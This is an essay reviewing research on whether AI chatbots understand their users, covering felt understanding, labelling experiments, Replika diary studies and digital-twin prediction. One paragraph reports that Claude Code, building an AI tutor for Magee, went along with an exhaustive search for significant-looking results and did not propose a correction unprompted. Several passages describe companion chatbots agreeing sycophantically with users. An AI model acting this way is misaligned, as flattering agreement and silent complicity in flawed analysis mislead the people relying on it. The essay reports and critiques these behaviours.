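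Sarkar's worry about Maya draws on another of Winnicott's ideas, the good-enough mother, who sometimes fails to anticipate what her child needs. These failures help the child learn to cope and develop a sense of being a separate person. Lira never fails in this way, but her designers could make her fail on purpose. Sarkar sees advantages in such engineered friction. Designers could adjust the amount, offer it to people whom ordinary conflict would overwhelm, and withdraw it as they grew more resilient. But Sarkar doubts that designed discomfort can give people the experience of meeting another will that is like their own in kind, wants different things, and can affect the world independently of them.

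The doubt seems right about some kinds of engineered friction. If Maya knows that Lira objects to one opinion in ten because of a setting, the objection is evidence about the setting. But designers could instead train a system to say what it concludes from the evidence, without knowing in advance when it would disagree with Maya. Its disagreement would still come from its design, but it would also depend on what Maya had said, so she could learn something from it.

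Sarkar also distinguishes disagreeing with someone from meaning something different by the same words. Two people can disagree about whether the sister behaved badly while agreeing about what a birthday is. But perhaps the woman thinks of a birthday as the day each year when people show whether you count, while her sister thinks of it as a party for children. They could argue for hours about who forgot what without noticing this difference. Sarkar's example is Franz and Sabina, the lovers in Milan Kundera's *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, who attach different private meanings to words such as "fidelity" and "music". An AI companion that always translated other people's meanings into the user's terms would never force the user to discover such a difference.

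Sarkar leaves open whether a chatbot could mean something different from its user, and not merely disagree. A language model has learned the word "birthday" from a great many people who meant different things by it, so it can describe what a birthday is in a family that ignores them. But it has no birthdays of its own, and hence no meaning that it would find hard to give up. Hearing what a birthday might mean to her sister could still be enough for the woman's immediate purposes.

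Magee tried to design recognition into an AI tutor by prompting it to treat the learner as an autonomous subject. Across three language models, these prompts raised tutoring quality by 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations, a very large improvement, mainly by making the worst tutoring less bad. However, language models also played the learner and the judge, so there was no one for the tutor to recognise. The experiment shows only that instructions derived from Hegel can make a tutor behave in ways that another model rates highly.

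How Magee carried out the research is more revealing. Claude Code, an AI programming system, built the tutor and wrote up the results under Magee's direction. During an exploratory phase, they searched the data exhaustively for results that looked significant, which is a well-known way to fool oneself. Claude challenged Magee's ideas at other times, but it went along with this search. It never suggested a major correction, though it produced a thorough plan for one when Magee asked. Hegel's master has the same problem, since his servant's approval is least useful when he has made a mistake.

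### Three researchers and their Replikas

In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) describe an experiment on themselves that provides some evidence of how a companion chatbot behaves when users give it something to resist. In September 2023, each began using the free version of Replika, which its makers advertise as "Always on your side", and kept a diary for about two weeks. They pretended to hold views they didn't hold to find out whether the chatbot would confirm whatever they believed.

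One researcher complained nastily to Replika about a colleague on sick leave, and was surprised when it suggested giving the colleague the benefit of the doubt and talking to them. Replika also resisted when researchers pretended to be hostile to gay and transgender people and to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. But when one researcher praised blanket government surveillance of private communications, it agreed warmly and compared this to having a big extended family watching over us.

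So even a chatbot that promises to take the user's side sometimes resists, but the pattern doesn't suggest that it was responding to the particular person. On gender identity it was "quite doctrinaire" and stonewalled difficult questions, which looks more like following a rule about the topic than making a judgement about the user. When the researchers pointed out that it had contradicted itself, it apologised and said it must have mixed things up. By Gadamer's standard it did badly in both cases, because neither its firmness nor its apologies seemed to depend on anyone's reasons.

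Three diaries about a free product from 2023 are weak evidence of what current systems do, but Monti and colleagues' main argument is that a chatbot of this kind cannot reciprocate at all, however good it becomes. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who fully communicate can contest each other's claims, including the claim to be sincere. Replika says it has missed you, but in their view it has no feeling that could make this sincere. It also can't work out with you what principles it should follow, because the company has already set the limits. They also draw on the ethics of care, which treats caring as a response to vulnerability by someone who is vulnerable too. They think a user who confides her needs to Replika is confiding in no one, which they call dehumanising and a harm to her dignity, even if every reply is kind.

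Users can still care about a chatbot that doesn't reciprocate. One of the three knew how language models work, but still felt sorry for the Replika when it sounded confused and apologetic, and eventually bought it some jeans.

The argument is a strong criticism of advertising an "AI companion who cares", but its bearing on understanding is less clear. Patients confide in therapists who tell them almost nothing in return, and these therapists understand many of them well. Monti and colleagues could answer that the therapist is capable of reciprocating and knows what it is to need help. Those traits may explain why a patient wants a human therapist, but that doesn't show that the therapist's understanding consists in them. Their claim that a chatbot can't properly respond when someone contests what it says is also weaker for systems that can look up the answer, though it remains as strong for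 statements about the chatbot's own feelings.

### Part of understanding, evidence of it, or good for you

People who say that a real friend must be able to resist you may mean that resistance is part of what understanding is, that it is evidence of understanding, or that it is good for a person. One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two, but people arguing about chatbots often conflate them.

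A reader who has spent thirty years with the letters of a dead novelist may understand her better than anyone who met her, even though the two have never spoken and she can't object to anything the reader thinks. This example fits Gadamer's view, since he was chiefly interested in how we understand texts and thought readers could discover from a text that they had misread it. The reader may have to abandon a favourite theory because one letter doesn't fit it. But only the reader learns anything, so accountability on both sides can't be a condition of all understanding, though it may still be needed for the kind that two people reach in conversation.

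Actual disagreement can't be necessary either, since a friend could work through Ava's reasons for herself and agree with all of them. Understanding Ava doesn't even require being willing to speak up if she is wrong. A courtier too afraid to resist a vain king may praise him every day and still understand him completely.

The courtier does have a judgement of his own. He has worked out what the king is like, and his view would be different if the king were different, whatever he says aloud. The first claim therefore seems right that understanding a person requires independence from them, but it doesn't require opposing them. The need for independence is close to Dishaw's complaint that Mia only reflected Ava's beliefs back to her, and to the accurate-model view that a model should track the person instead of her latest message. Like the courtier, a chatbot might form a view of the woman that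 differs from her own and keep it to itself.

The second claim is about evidence. The king can't learn from the courtier's constant praise whether anyone at court understands him, but resistance is no better as evidence if everyone gets the same resistance. A fortune-teller who tells every client "You're less confident than you seem" contradicts many of them without understanding any, and Replika would probably have stonewalled anybody. A listener gives better evidence of understanding by objecting where the woman's story doesn't add up and stopping when she explains, and that listener's agreement is then evidence too.

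Anat Perry makes the third claim in the Harvard Thinking podcast. She says chatbots that always take your side don't create "the friction that we need from human relationships". Sometimes a friend has to tell you to get out of bed, or that you did something wrong and should apologise. Nobody enjoys this, but Perry says it is how we grow socially and morally.

That is plausible, and researchers have measured some effects of chatbots agreeing too readily, but it isn't a claim about understanding. A stranger on a bus who tells the woman to stop shouting at her sister on the phone may do her a great deal of good while knowing nothing about either of them. Someone who understands her perfectly may see that tonight is the wrong time to say anything. The claim also isn't quite Winnicott's view, though both he and Perry value something that an endlessly agreeable companion lacks. Perry's friend helps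 by making a demand, whereas Winnicott's analyst helps by staying and not retaliating.

### People who think better without friction

Not everyone finds friction helpful. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object to treating people who value long conversations with AI as confused about what it is. They often use the example of neurodivergent people (autistic people and others whose minds work in less typical ways). In ordinary conversation, many of them have to monitor faces, guess at hints, and hide habits that others find odd. They don't have to do this with a chatbot, which doesn't get tired or penalise anyone for an unusual way of talking. Bye and Kuhlmann say that for some people these are the conditions "under which thinking becomes easier". They add that, for many of the users critics worry about most, the alternative to a chatbot is often silence.

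Their position paper relies on other people's studies and offers no new data about how well anyone thinks. It also does not claim that the chatbots understood anyone.

Still, this is a good reply to anyone who thinks friction as such is good for people. Some of the friction in conversation burdens some people much more than others. Benjamin's cycle of breakdown and repair also depends on the other person coming back the next day. Someone whose odd remarks have usually ended friendships may have learned little from breakdowns except to keep quiet.

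But the strain of reading a face is different from having one's ideas challenged. Bye and Kuhlmann compare the conversations they are defending to supervised intellectual work and Socratic exchange, in both of which someone keeps finding fault with what you say. A chatbot could spare a user all the social effort and still tell her that the third step of her argument doesn't follow. She might even take it better from a chatbot, because she wouldn't have to wonder whether it was annoyed with her. If so, removing social friction could make it easier to be corrected, which is what matters to Gadamer and in the dialogical account.

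### Another kind of other

Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that a person talking to a chatbot is, in the relevant sense, alone. *Beyond humanism (2024)* questions this. It points out that most users know they are talking to a machine, so calling their attachment a delusion explains it too quickly. It borrows Donna Haraway's idea of "significant otherness". Haraway, who writes about science and about people's relations with animals, holds that people become who they are partly through dealings with creatures and machines that are neither human nor mere symbols of something human.

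Haraway's example is the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who noticed his cat looking at him while he stood naked in his bathroom. This became the starting point for a lecture about how philosophers have thought of "the animal". Haraway admires the lecture but complains that he never became curious about what the cat was doing. *Beyond humanism* similarly complains that Weizenbaum was so sure ELIZA's users were deluded that he couldn't see the pleasure, play or even healing their conversations might involve.

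The philosopher Don Ihde used a more modest term, "quasi-others", for machines that seem to have a life of their own, such as a spinning top or a sports car. A chatbot fits the term better than either because it answers. It can surprise the woman, it has verbal habits that she didn't choose and may not like, and an update can change it overnight without her consent. To that extent it is outside her control, and comparing it to a diary is unfair.

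This is a reason to study what happens between people and chatbots before calling it an illusion, but it doesn't show that chatbots understand anyone. A spinning top can veer in an unexpected direction without understanding anything. Derrida's cat was separate from him in Winnicott's sense and had plans of her own, but she had no idea why he was embarrassed.

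## Does feeling understood show that one has been understood?

A user who says that a chatbot understands her is usually going by how the conversation felt. That feeling can be good evidence that she was understood without being infallible, but only if people feel understood more often when someone has understood them than when nobody has, and if the feeling is fairly hard to produce in any other way.

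The question matters even to someone who thinks understanding is just responding well, as long as a good reply has to fit the person's actual situation.

### Couples, and a horoscope

Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Investigating the Role of Two Types of Understanding in Relationship Well-Being*, asked newlyweds how understood they felt by their spouses and separately tested how much the spouses knew about each other. Feeling understood predicted how well the marriage was going, but accurate knowledge did little to predict it. If the feeling had closely tracked the knowledge, the two should have predicted much the same things.

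But knowing someone's traits is only part of comprehending them. A husband might describe his wife's traits inaccurately on a questionnaire and still know why she went quiet at dinner. The psychologist William Ickes calls the ability to infer another person's specific thoughts and feelings empathic accuracy, and he developed a way to test it. He films two people talking. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other watches the same recording, stopped at the same points, and guesses what she wrote. Raters score how closely each guess matches what she wrote.

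In *Everyday Mind Reading* (2003), Ickes reports that on tests of inferring another person's thoughts, strangers get roughly a fifth of the available points and close friends and spouses get about a third. Even people who know each other well therefore miss most of what the other is thinking, yet many of them presumably feel well understood. Greater accuracy also doesn't always help a relationship. In *When the Head Protects the Heart*, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone (1995) had dating couples discuss attractive people whom one of them might meet. The partners with most reason to feel threatened were the worst at reading each other's thoughts, and their relationships were more likely to last.

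People can also feel understood when no one has tried to understand them. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his 39 students a personality test. A week later he handed each of them a written sketch, supposedly of their own personality. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had put the text together largely from an astrology book. It told the students, for example, that they had a great need for other people to like them. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on average.

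Forer's demonstration shows that people can recognise themselves in a text whose author knew nothing about them as individuals. It doesn't show whether an accurate sketch would have been rated higher, because every sketch was equally generic. The students were also judging a description rather than a listener, and they thought it was based on their own tests. They might have been less impressed if Forer had told them where he got it.

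### Disagreement and bad listening

Suppose the woman whose sister forgot her birthday explains everything to a friend, who listens carefully and then says that cutting her sister off would be a mistake. The woman may well accuse the friend of not listening.

In *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, Ren and Schaumberg (2024) tested whether people confuse the two. Across 11 studies with 3,396 adults, they kept the listener's behaviour the same or varied it separately from agreement, and speakers learned whether the listener agreed only after the conversation. Speakers consistently thought that listeners who disagreed had listened less well, even when the researchers controlled for how much the speakers liked the listener.

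The listener disagreed after the listening was over, so the disagreement couldn't have made the listening worse. Ren and Schaumberg think speakers believe their own views are correct and infer that anyone who still disagrees can't have taken in what they said.

This inference is sometimes reasonable. If I tell a colleague that the bridge is closed and she sets off for it, I am right to wonder whether she heard me. But a listener can understand someone and still disagree, as the mediator between the two sisters does.

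The result creates a problem for nearly all research on felt understanding, because a rating of how well someone understood you may partly measure how much they agreed with you. If agreement raises the rating by itself, a listener who agrees with everyone will get better ratings than one who comprehends people equally well but sometimes disagrees. For example, if agreement added one point on a seven-point scale, a chatbot that agrees nine times in ten would average 0.3 points more than one that comprehends its users equally well but agrees six times in ten.

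Ren and Schaumberg studied judgements of listening, which differs from comprehension because someone can listen attentively and miss the point. But people who mistake agreement for listening probably also mistake it for understanding, which is harder to observe.

### A reply from Bing Chat

Accuracy, agreement and affection are hard to separate in a marriage, but an experimenter can at least choose who writes a reply and who the recipient believes wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both in *AI can help people feel heard*.

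Researchers asked people recruited online to describe a complex situation they were dealing with and to rate from 1 to 7 how much happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust they felt about it. Some later received a reply from another participant, whom the researchers had instructed to make them feel understood. Others received one from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, which the researchers had prompted to respond empathetically and at about the same length. The researchers told some recipients that their reply came from a person and others that it came from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it. 456 people returned to rate their replies.

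*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics that reanalyses the study's data, gives the average differences in points on the rating scales:

| What recipients rated | Written by Bing Chat rather than a person | Labelled as AI rather than human |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Whether the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
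| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

People felt more heard when Bing Chat had written the reply and less heard when they thought it had. There was no sign that the label naming the writer mattered more for one kind of reply than for the other. The two effects "essentially cancel each other out," Wakslak said in a USC press release (2024), so people who knew their reply came from a chatbot felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a person.

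Neither effect is enormous. The label's effect on feeling heard is about half a standard deviation. Suppose you picked at random one person who thought a human had replied and one who thought Bing Chat had. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, the first would have felt more heard about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The label reduced recipients' feeling of being heard about twice as much as it reduced the reply's rated accuracy, and it reduced their sense of connection the most. It seems many recipients could think a reply summed up their situation correctly and still feel less heard because a machine had written it.

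The human replies came from untrained strangers, and a comparison with a friend or a therapist might have come out differently. Still, the result supports the claim by Inzlicht and colleagues that machines can give people some of what they want from empathy. It is less clearly evidence of comprehension, because the scale for feeling heard combined six ratings of how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the reply made people feel. An agreeable listener could raise most of these ratings without understanding much.

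The teaching page prints ten of Bing Chat's replies, and their wording is repetitive. Eight say that something "sounds like a very" difficult, stressful or similarly unpleasant situation. Seven tell the recipient what they deserve, such as happiness or some peace of mind. These phrases are general enough to fit many people, like the statements Forer took from an astrology book. But the replies also contain details that the book couldn't have supplied. One tells a woman who is thinking of sending her son to live with his father that doing so wouldn't mean she was giving up on him.

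Outside raters later compared the two kinds of reply and found that Bing Chat focused on emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. Yin and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard. In the reanalysis, the amount of emotional support accounts for about 3% of the variation in feeling heard, and the amount of practical advice accounts for almost none. Support helped a little, but these data show no sign that advice made people feel less heard, so the man who told Chen and Hiniker that he was tired of his therapist's suggestions may not be typical.

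### How well Bing Chat guessed

Yin and colleagues also tested accuracy without relying on how anyone felt about the reply. Bing Chat and the human responders each guessed the recipient's six emotion ratings, and the score was the average gap between the guesses and the recipient's own ratings. The woman who was thinking of sending her son away had rated her sadness at 7, fear at 5, anger at 5, surprise at 4, disgust at 3 and happiness at 2. Bing Chat guessed 6, 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1, in the same order. Its guesses were off by a total of five points, an average of 0.83 per rating.

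Overall, Bing Chat guessed recipients' emotions better than the people did. This matters more for the accurate-model view than recipients' satisfaction does, since pleasing someone doesn't help one guess what she wrote on a form beforehand. Bing Chat also made recipients feel more heard, so feeling and accuracy went together in this experiment, at least when one compares Bing Chat with the people.

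But people may have felt more heard for reasons other than how accurately Bing Chat read them, since its replies also differed from the human ones in other ways, including the emotional support they offered. One can also guess emotions fairly well without knowing much about the individual. A man deciding whether to repair his truck or buy another rated his happiness at 4 and his fear and anger at 1. Bing Chat guessed 1 for happiness and 3 for fear and anger, and told him this sounded like a very stressful situation. Apparently it was guessing how people in general feel about such decisions. He gave the reply a middling score for making him feel heard.

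The teaching page shows both sets of emotion ratings for 16 participants. Bing Chat's guesses were off by 1.19 points on average. Guessing the same six numbers for everyone, without reading what they had said, would have been off by 1.42 points if the numbers were chosen in hindsight to fit the group. Sixteen people are too few to settle anything, and using hindsight makes the constant guess look more accurate. But the comparison suggests that much of a good score comes from knowing what people are usually like. Only Bing Chat's advantage over the constant guess would show that it had learned something about these particular people.

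The experiment also did not test whether Bing Chat understood the woman's reasons for sending her son away, or what would have changed her mind.

### The same words under two names

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional experiences and received replies, all written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that a person had replied and others that an AI had. Those who believed a person had replied rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. They were also more likely to feel understood, according to the publisher's release, Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*.

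The title of that release is exaggerated, because people rated the replies as empathic whether they were labelled as AI or human. Zhao (2025) repeated one of the studies on a smaller scale with a newer model, analysing 272 people's ratings (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). The replies averaged about 8.5 out of 10 when people thought an AI had written them and 9.2 when they thought a person had. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

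Zhao excluded eight people because the model missed the point of what they wrote. One had described an emotional experience as "Asking about natal charts," and the model explained what natal charts are. Excluding them makes sense in a study of labels, because a reply that misses the point would give the label away or spoil the comparison. But it means the study provides little evidence about how people feel when a reply is wrong.

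The AI label reduces how empathic people find some kinds of reply more than others. In some of Rubin and colleagues' studies, the replies emphasised different parts of empathy: understanding what the person felt, sharing the feeling, or caring about it. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that people found the replies emphasising understanding almost equally empathic under both labels. They found the replies emphasising sharing or caring more empathic when labelled as human.

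This fits what Cao and colleagues heard from chatbot users, who mostly said that chatbots understood but did not care. But the pattern is uncertain. When Zhao had people rate the understanding in a reply separately, the AI label still lowered the rating slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. And in Yin and colleagues' data, the AI label clearly made people less willing to say that the responder had understood them. People may be more willing to call a machine's reply understanding than to say that the machine has understood them.

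Believing that an AI was involved lowers people's ratings of some qualities of a reply but not others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers judged medical advice less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but just as easy to follow. They rated advice from a human working with an AI about the same as advice from an AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that even people who thought a human had replied to them rated the reply as less empathic the more they suspected that the writer had used AI.

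### What a label effect proves

In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, a language model read each person's story and wrote the reply, whichever source the researchers named on the label. What the model comprehended, if anything, did not depend on the label. Since the researchers assigned the labels, the difference in ratings must come from what people believed about the source. So the feeling of being understood depends on those beliefs as well as on the reply, and it can change while comprehension stays the same.

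If being understood is simply feeling understood, then telling a user the truth about who wrote a reply makes the writer understand the user less, even though the writer has already finished and the reply has not changed. Reis and Shaver's model avoids this odd consequence because it was meant only to explain closeness, and it would predict a label effect.

Whether the label effect is a bias depends on whether machines understand people, so we can't use the effect to decide whether they do. Yin calls it a "bias against AI," and people who already liked AI did show less of it. But using what you know about a source to interpret its words isn't necessarily a mistake. "I know how you feel" means more from a widow than from a teenager who has never lost anyone. Someone who thinks that people usually mean such things and that machines only produce the words has a reason to give the machine's words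 less weight.

For the same reason, the effect doesn't show that chatbots fail to understand people. The human-label group felt more understood, but they were wrong about who was replying. If only humans can understand people, as Fuchs holds, then this group felt understood when nobody had understood them. If the model did comprehend the participants' stories, then people in the other group may have felt less understood than they were. The accurate-model view is compatible with either possibility, because it doesn't use feelings as the test of understanding.

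People's choices support Dishaw's view more than their ratings of replies do. Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Some were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, without getting a reply. This is hard to explain if all they wanted was a fitting response. They may have wanted to be present in another person's thoughts, which is what Dishaw thinks Ava wanted from Mia.

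A team led by Joshua Wenger found a similar preference in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their four studies, people rated ChatGPT's replies as better at making them feel heard, yet they chose to hear from a human between 57% and 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*. The preference was modest, but many people evidently want something from being understood besides the feeling of it.

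All these experiments used short exchanges, and a label may matter less once people are absorbed in talking. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation. They benefited emotionally and felt closer to their partner whether they believed it was a person or an AI. This suggests that some of the benefit of confiding in someone comes from the act of confiding. That is encouraging for lonely people, but it makes the benefits of a conversation even weaker evidence that the listener understood anything.

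### Believing there is a mind there

Labels such as "AI" evoke many beliefs at once, including beliefs about competence, effort and sincerity. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried to change only people's belief about whether an AI has a mind. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs and a museum, and had each talk for 15 minutes to Jackie, a companion made with Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie reflects, responds thoughtfully and has a "deep mind and emotion," while the other half read that Jackie draws on a database and simulates social functions without having a mind.

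People who had read about a mind rated Jackie somewhat higher on its potential to be in sync with them and share experiences, but they didn't think it more likely to inspire or improve them. Both groups remained sceptical of Jackie as a companion.

This is weak evidence, and it bears on felt understanding only indirectly, since Banks and Li asked about companionship. With 23 people in each group, the averages are imprecise. The descriptions may not even have changed what people believed. When asked afterwards what sort of thing Jackie was, the two groups gave answers that differed in the expected direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Banks and Li put more weight on the finding that people who already believed AI can feel things were more inclined to think they could be in sync with Jackie, but such people may simply like AI more.

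If larger studies confirm the result, it will help explain why people feel less understood when a response is labeled "AI". A user who feels in sync with a chatbot may be relying on the belief that someone is there. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supplied the understanding themselves, and holding this belief would be one way to do that.

### Separating comprehension from agreement

Yin and colleagues varied who wrote the reply, and Rubin and colleagues varied who people thought had written it. Neither team varied whether the writer had comprehended the person while keeping everything else the same, or whether the writer agreed with what the person wanted to do. So feeling understood may track comprehension quite well once one allows for the effect of who people think wrote the reply, or it may mostly track agreement. The results also don't test the view that a listener has to be able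 to resist, because hardly anyone in the experiments met with resistance.

An experiment could settle which it is by varying comprehension and agreement independently. Suppose researchers recruit people who are about to make a decision in a quarrel. Before seeing any reply, each person privately records why they are inclined to decide as they are, and what would change their mind. The woman writes that she is tired of always being the one who makes the effort, and that a late phone call from her sister wouldn't have helped. She might then get any of four replies:

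| | Takes her side | Thinks she is making a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets her reason right** | "You're tired of making all the effort. I'd stop speaking to her too." | "You're tired of making all the effort. I still wouldn't cut her off." |
| **Gets her reason wrong** | "You think she forgot you exist. I'd stop speaking to her too." | "You think she forgot you exist. I still wouldn't cut her off." |

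The replies in a real experiment would be longer than these examples, and they would match each other in warmth and length. The mistaken ones would have to be plausible, like the second reason here, because people would obviously notice a reply about natal charts. The researchers would then ask how well the person felt understood and, separately, how much they felt accepted and agreed with.

If feeling understood is good evidence of comprehension, people in the top row should feel much more understood than people in the bottom row, and the column should make little difference. If the feeling mostly reflects agreement, the column should matter more than the row. Based on Ren and Schaumberg's results, I expect the column to matter a good deal, but I am much less sure about the row. Forer's students accepted a description that fitted everyone, but the woman knows why she is angry and may dislike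 being told the wrong reason, even by someone on her side.

The most worrying result would be high ratings in the bottom left cell, where the reply misunderstands her and takes her side. If that happened, a company that judged its chatbot by how understood users felt couldn't tell from the ratings when the chatbot had misunderstood them.

Two additions would make the experiment more informative. The researchers could use Ren and Schaumberg's method of holding back the disagreement. The woman would first read and rate only the sentence about her reason, then read the verdict and rate the reply again. If her rating fell, it couldn't be because the writer's grasp of her reason had changed. The researchers could also tell half the people in each cell that a human had written the reply, to see whether people forgive a mistake more readily in a person.

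By Zhao's calculation, the experiment would need about 274 people, 137 on each side of the comparison, to detect a difference as large as the label effect in Rubin and colleagues' original study. Testing whether agreement matters more when the reply is wrong would take about four times as many people, if that difference were the same size, because it means comparing two uncertain differences.

Even a clear result would show only what affects the feeling of being understood. Someone who holds Grimm's view could say that the replies in the right-hand column show less understanding, since their writer doesn't think her reasons are good enough. A follower of Fuchs could say that a chatbot understands her in none of the four cells. But users' feelings can be evidence that a chatbot comprehends them only if those feelings differ between the rows, and nobody in these studies has checked whether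 they do.

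## How well do present systems know the individual they are talking to?

Researchers can test what a system knows about someone by having it predict her answers to questions, guess her feelings from her words, or choose a reply that suits what she said months earlier. They also look for information about her inside the model. None of these methods requires asking her how understood she feels. The best current systems predict people's attitudes well and read emotions from text fairly well. They are much worse at predicting what a particular person will do, and most of these tests show little about whether a system understands her reasons.

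### Predicting a person's answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI system interviewed each participant aloud for about two hours about their life, family, work and politics. Participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and told it to answer as that person would. They first used GPT-4o. A 2026 revision of the paper reports new results with Claude Opus 5.5.

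People don't always give the same answer twice. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their original answers. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by a retest figure like this. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a normalised accuracy of 1 means the model matches a person's original answers as well as her own answers two weeks later do.

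Take a typical participant and the 150 survey questions that the researchers scored. Converted from percentages, the results look like this:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched, out of 150 | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 53 | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 89 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 91 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 104 | 87% |
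| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and her other survey answers | 109 | 92% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 119 | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about her and always guessed the most common answer would score 75%, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that the model knows almost everything about her opinions. The demographic prediction is a more informative baseline. Her own consistency exceeds it by 28 answers, and the interview and survey together account for 18 of those, or about two-thirds.

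Retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose a woman has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicted her settled view would match her answer 90% of the time. A model with a normalised accuracy of 100% could therefore still get better at predicting her views.

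Still, on attitudes Claude Opus 5.5 meets the first requirement of the accurate-model view, which was to predict someone better than one could from knowing what people like her usually say. Park and colleagues also checked this by comparing their simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

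Some of this could be recall, because the interviewer had asked people about their lives and some of the answers were in the transcripts. In the transcripts of 200 participants, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the interview stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and implied the answer to another 31%. Many of the implied answers took little insight to infer. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years doesn't have a supervisor at work. Others relied on a generalisation, as when the model used a participant's remark that she was "very liberal or progressive" to infer her view of the death penalty. That inference draws on knowledge of liberals in general, although she had told the interviewer that she was one.

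Simulations given the interview were still 5 points more accurate than those given demographics on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, and the researchers don't fully know why. One clue is that randomly removing 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model seems to pick up a person's general outlook from a small part of the interview and to gain little from the rest. A correct answer also shows only that the model can predict what a person thinks, not that it can identify her reasons. A woman may oppose the death penalty because she distrusts the courts or because her brother is in prison, and her survey answer would be the same in either case.

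The model's predictions were worse for the economic games. In one game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, while participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. So a two-hour interview about someone's life, plus surveys, did not help the model predict how much money they would share.

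The interviews may be partly at fault. Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when incentives change. A person reading the transcripts might do no better. But predicting what the woman will do if her sister turns up at Christmas is probably more like predicting a choice with consequences than predicting a survey answer.

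Three of the authors later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

### Digital twins that resemble one another

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each. A digital twin is a model that is given one person's answers and has to respond as that person would. The first tests with this dataset reported a normalised accuracy of 88%, but did not compare the twins with simulations given only demographic information.

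Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 simulated the twins. The researchers scored each of the twins' answers by how close it was to the person's own answer on the scale, so an answer of 6 out of 7 scored 0.833 if the person had answered 5.

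The twins, which were given each person's answers to 500 questions, averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers added 0.002 to the demographic score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might predict 3 for both. The twins might predict 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic simulations. This measure is closer to what Latif and colleagues call distinctive accuracy, because it depends on how each person differs from the others.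 A correlation of 0.20 is low, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of the model given no information about any individual than to those of the person it was meant to represent.

Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may partly explain their much better results. But Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest, with a highest correlation of 0.232 across all setups. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews that covered much of the same ground and from answers to neighbouring survey questions, while Peng and colleagues asked about new things. Park and colleagues lost their advantage when they moved from the survey to the games.

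If that is right, current systems know a person fairly well on subjects close to those she has talked about, and much less well on more distant ones. This is a serious limitation, because a model of her is most useful when something happens that she hasn't discussed. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, so a system may know a person least well in the ways she is least typical.

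*Identity from the Outside* (2026), discussing the first version of Park and colleagues' study, points out how narrow this evidence is. Matching someone's recorded answers is not the same as behaving like her in a conversation with people who know her intimately. The narrowness is also an advantage for assessing understanding, because the twin isn't talking to the person it represents and so can't raise its score by being agreeable.

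### Reading what someone feels

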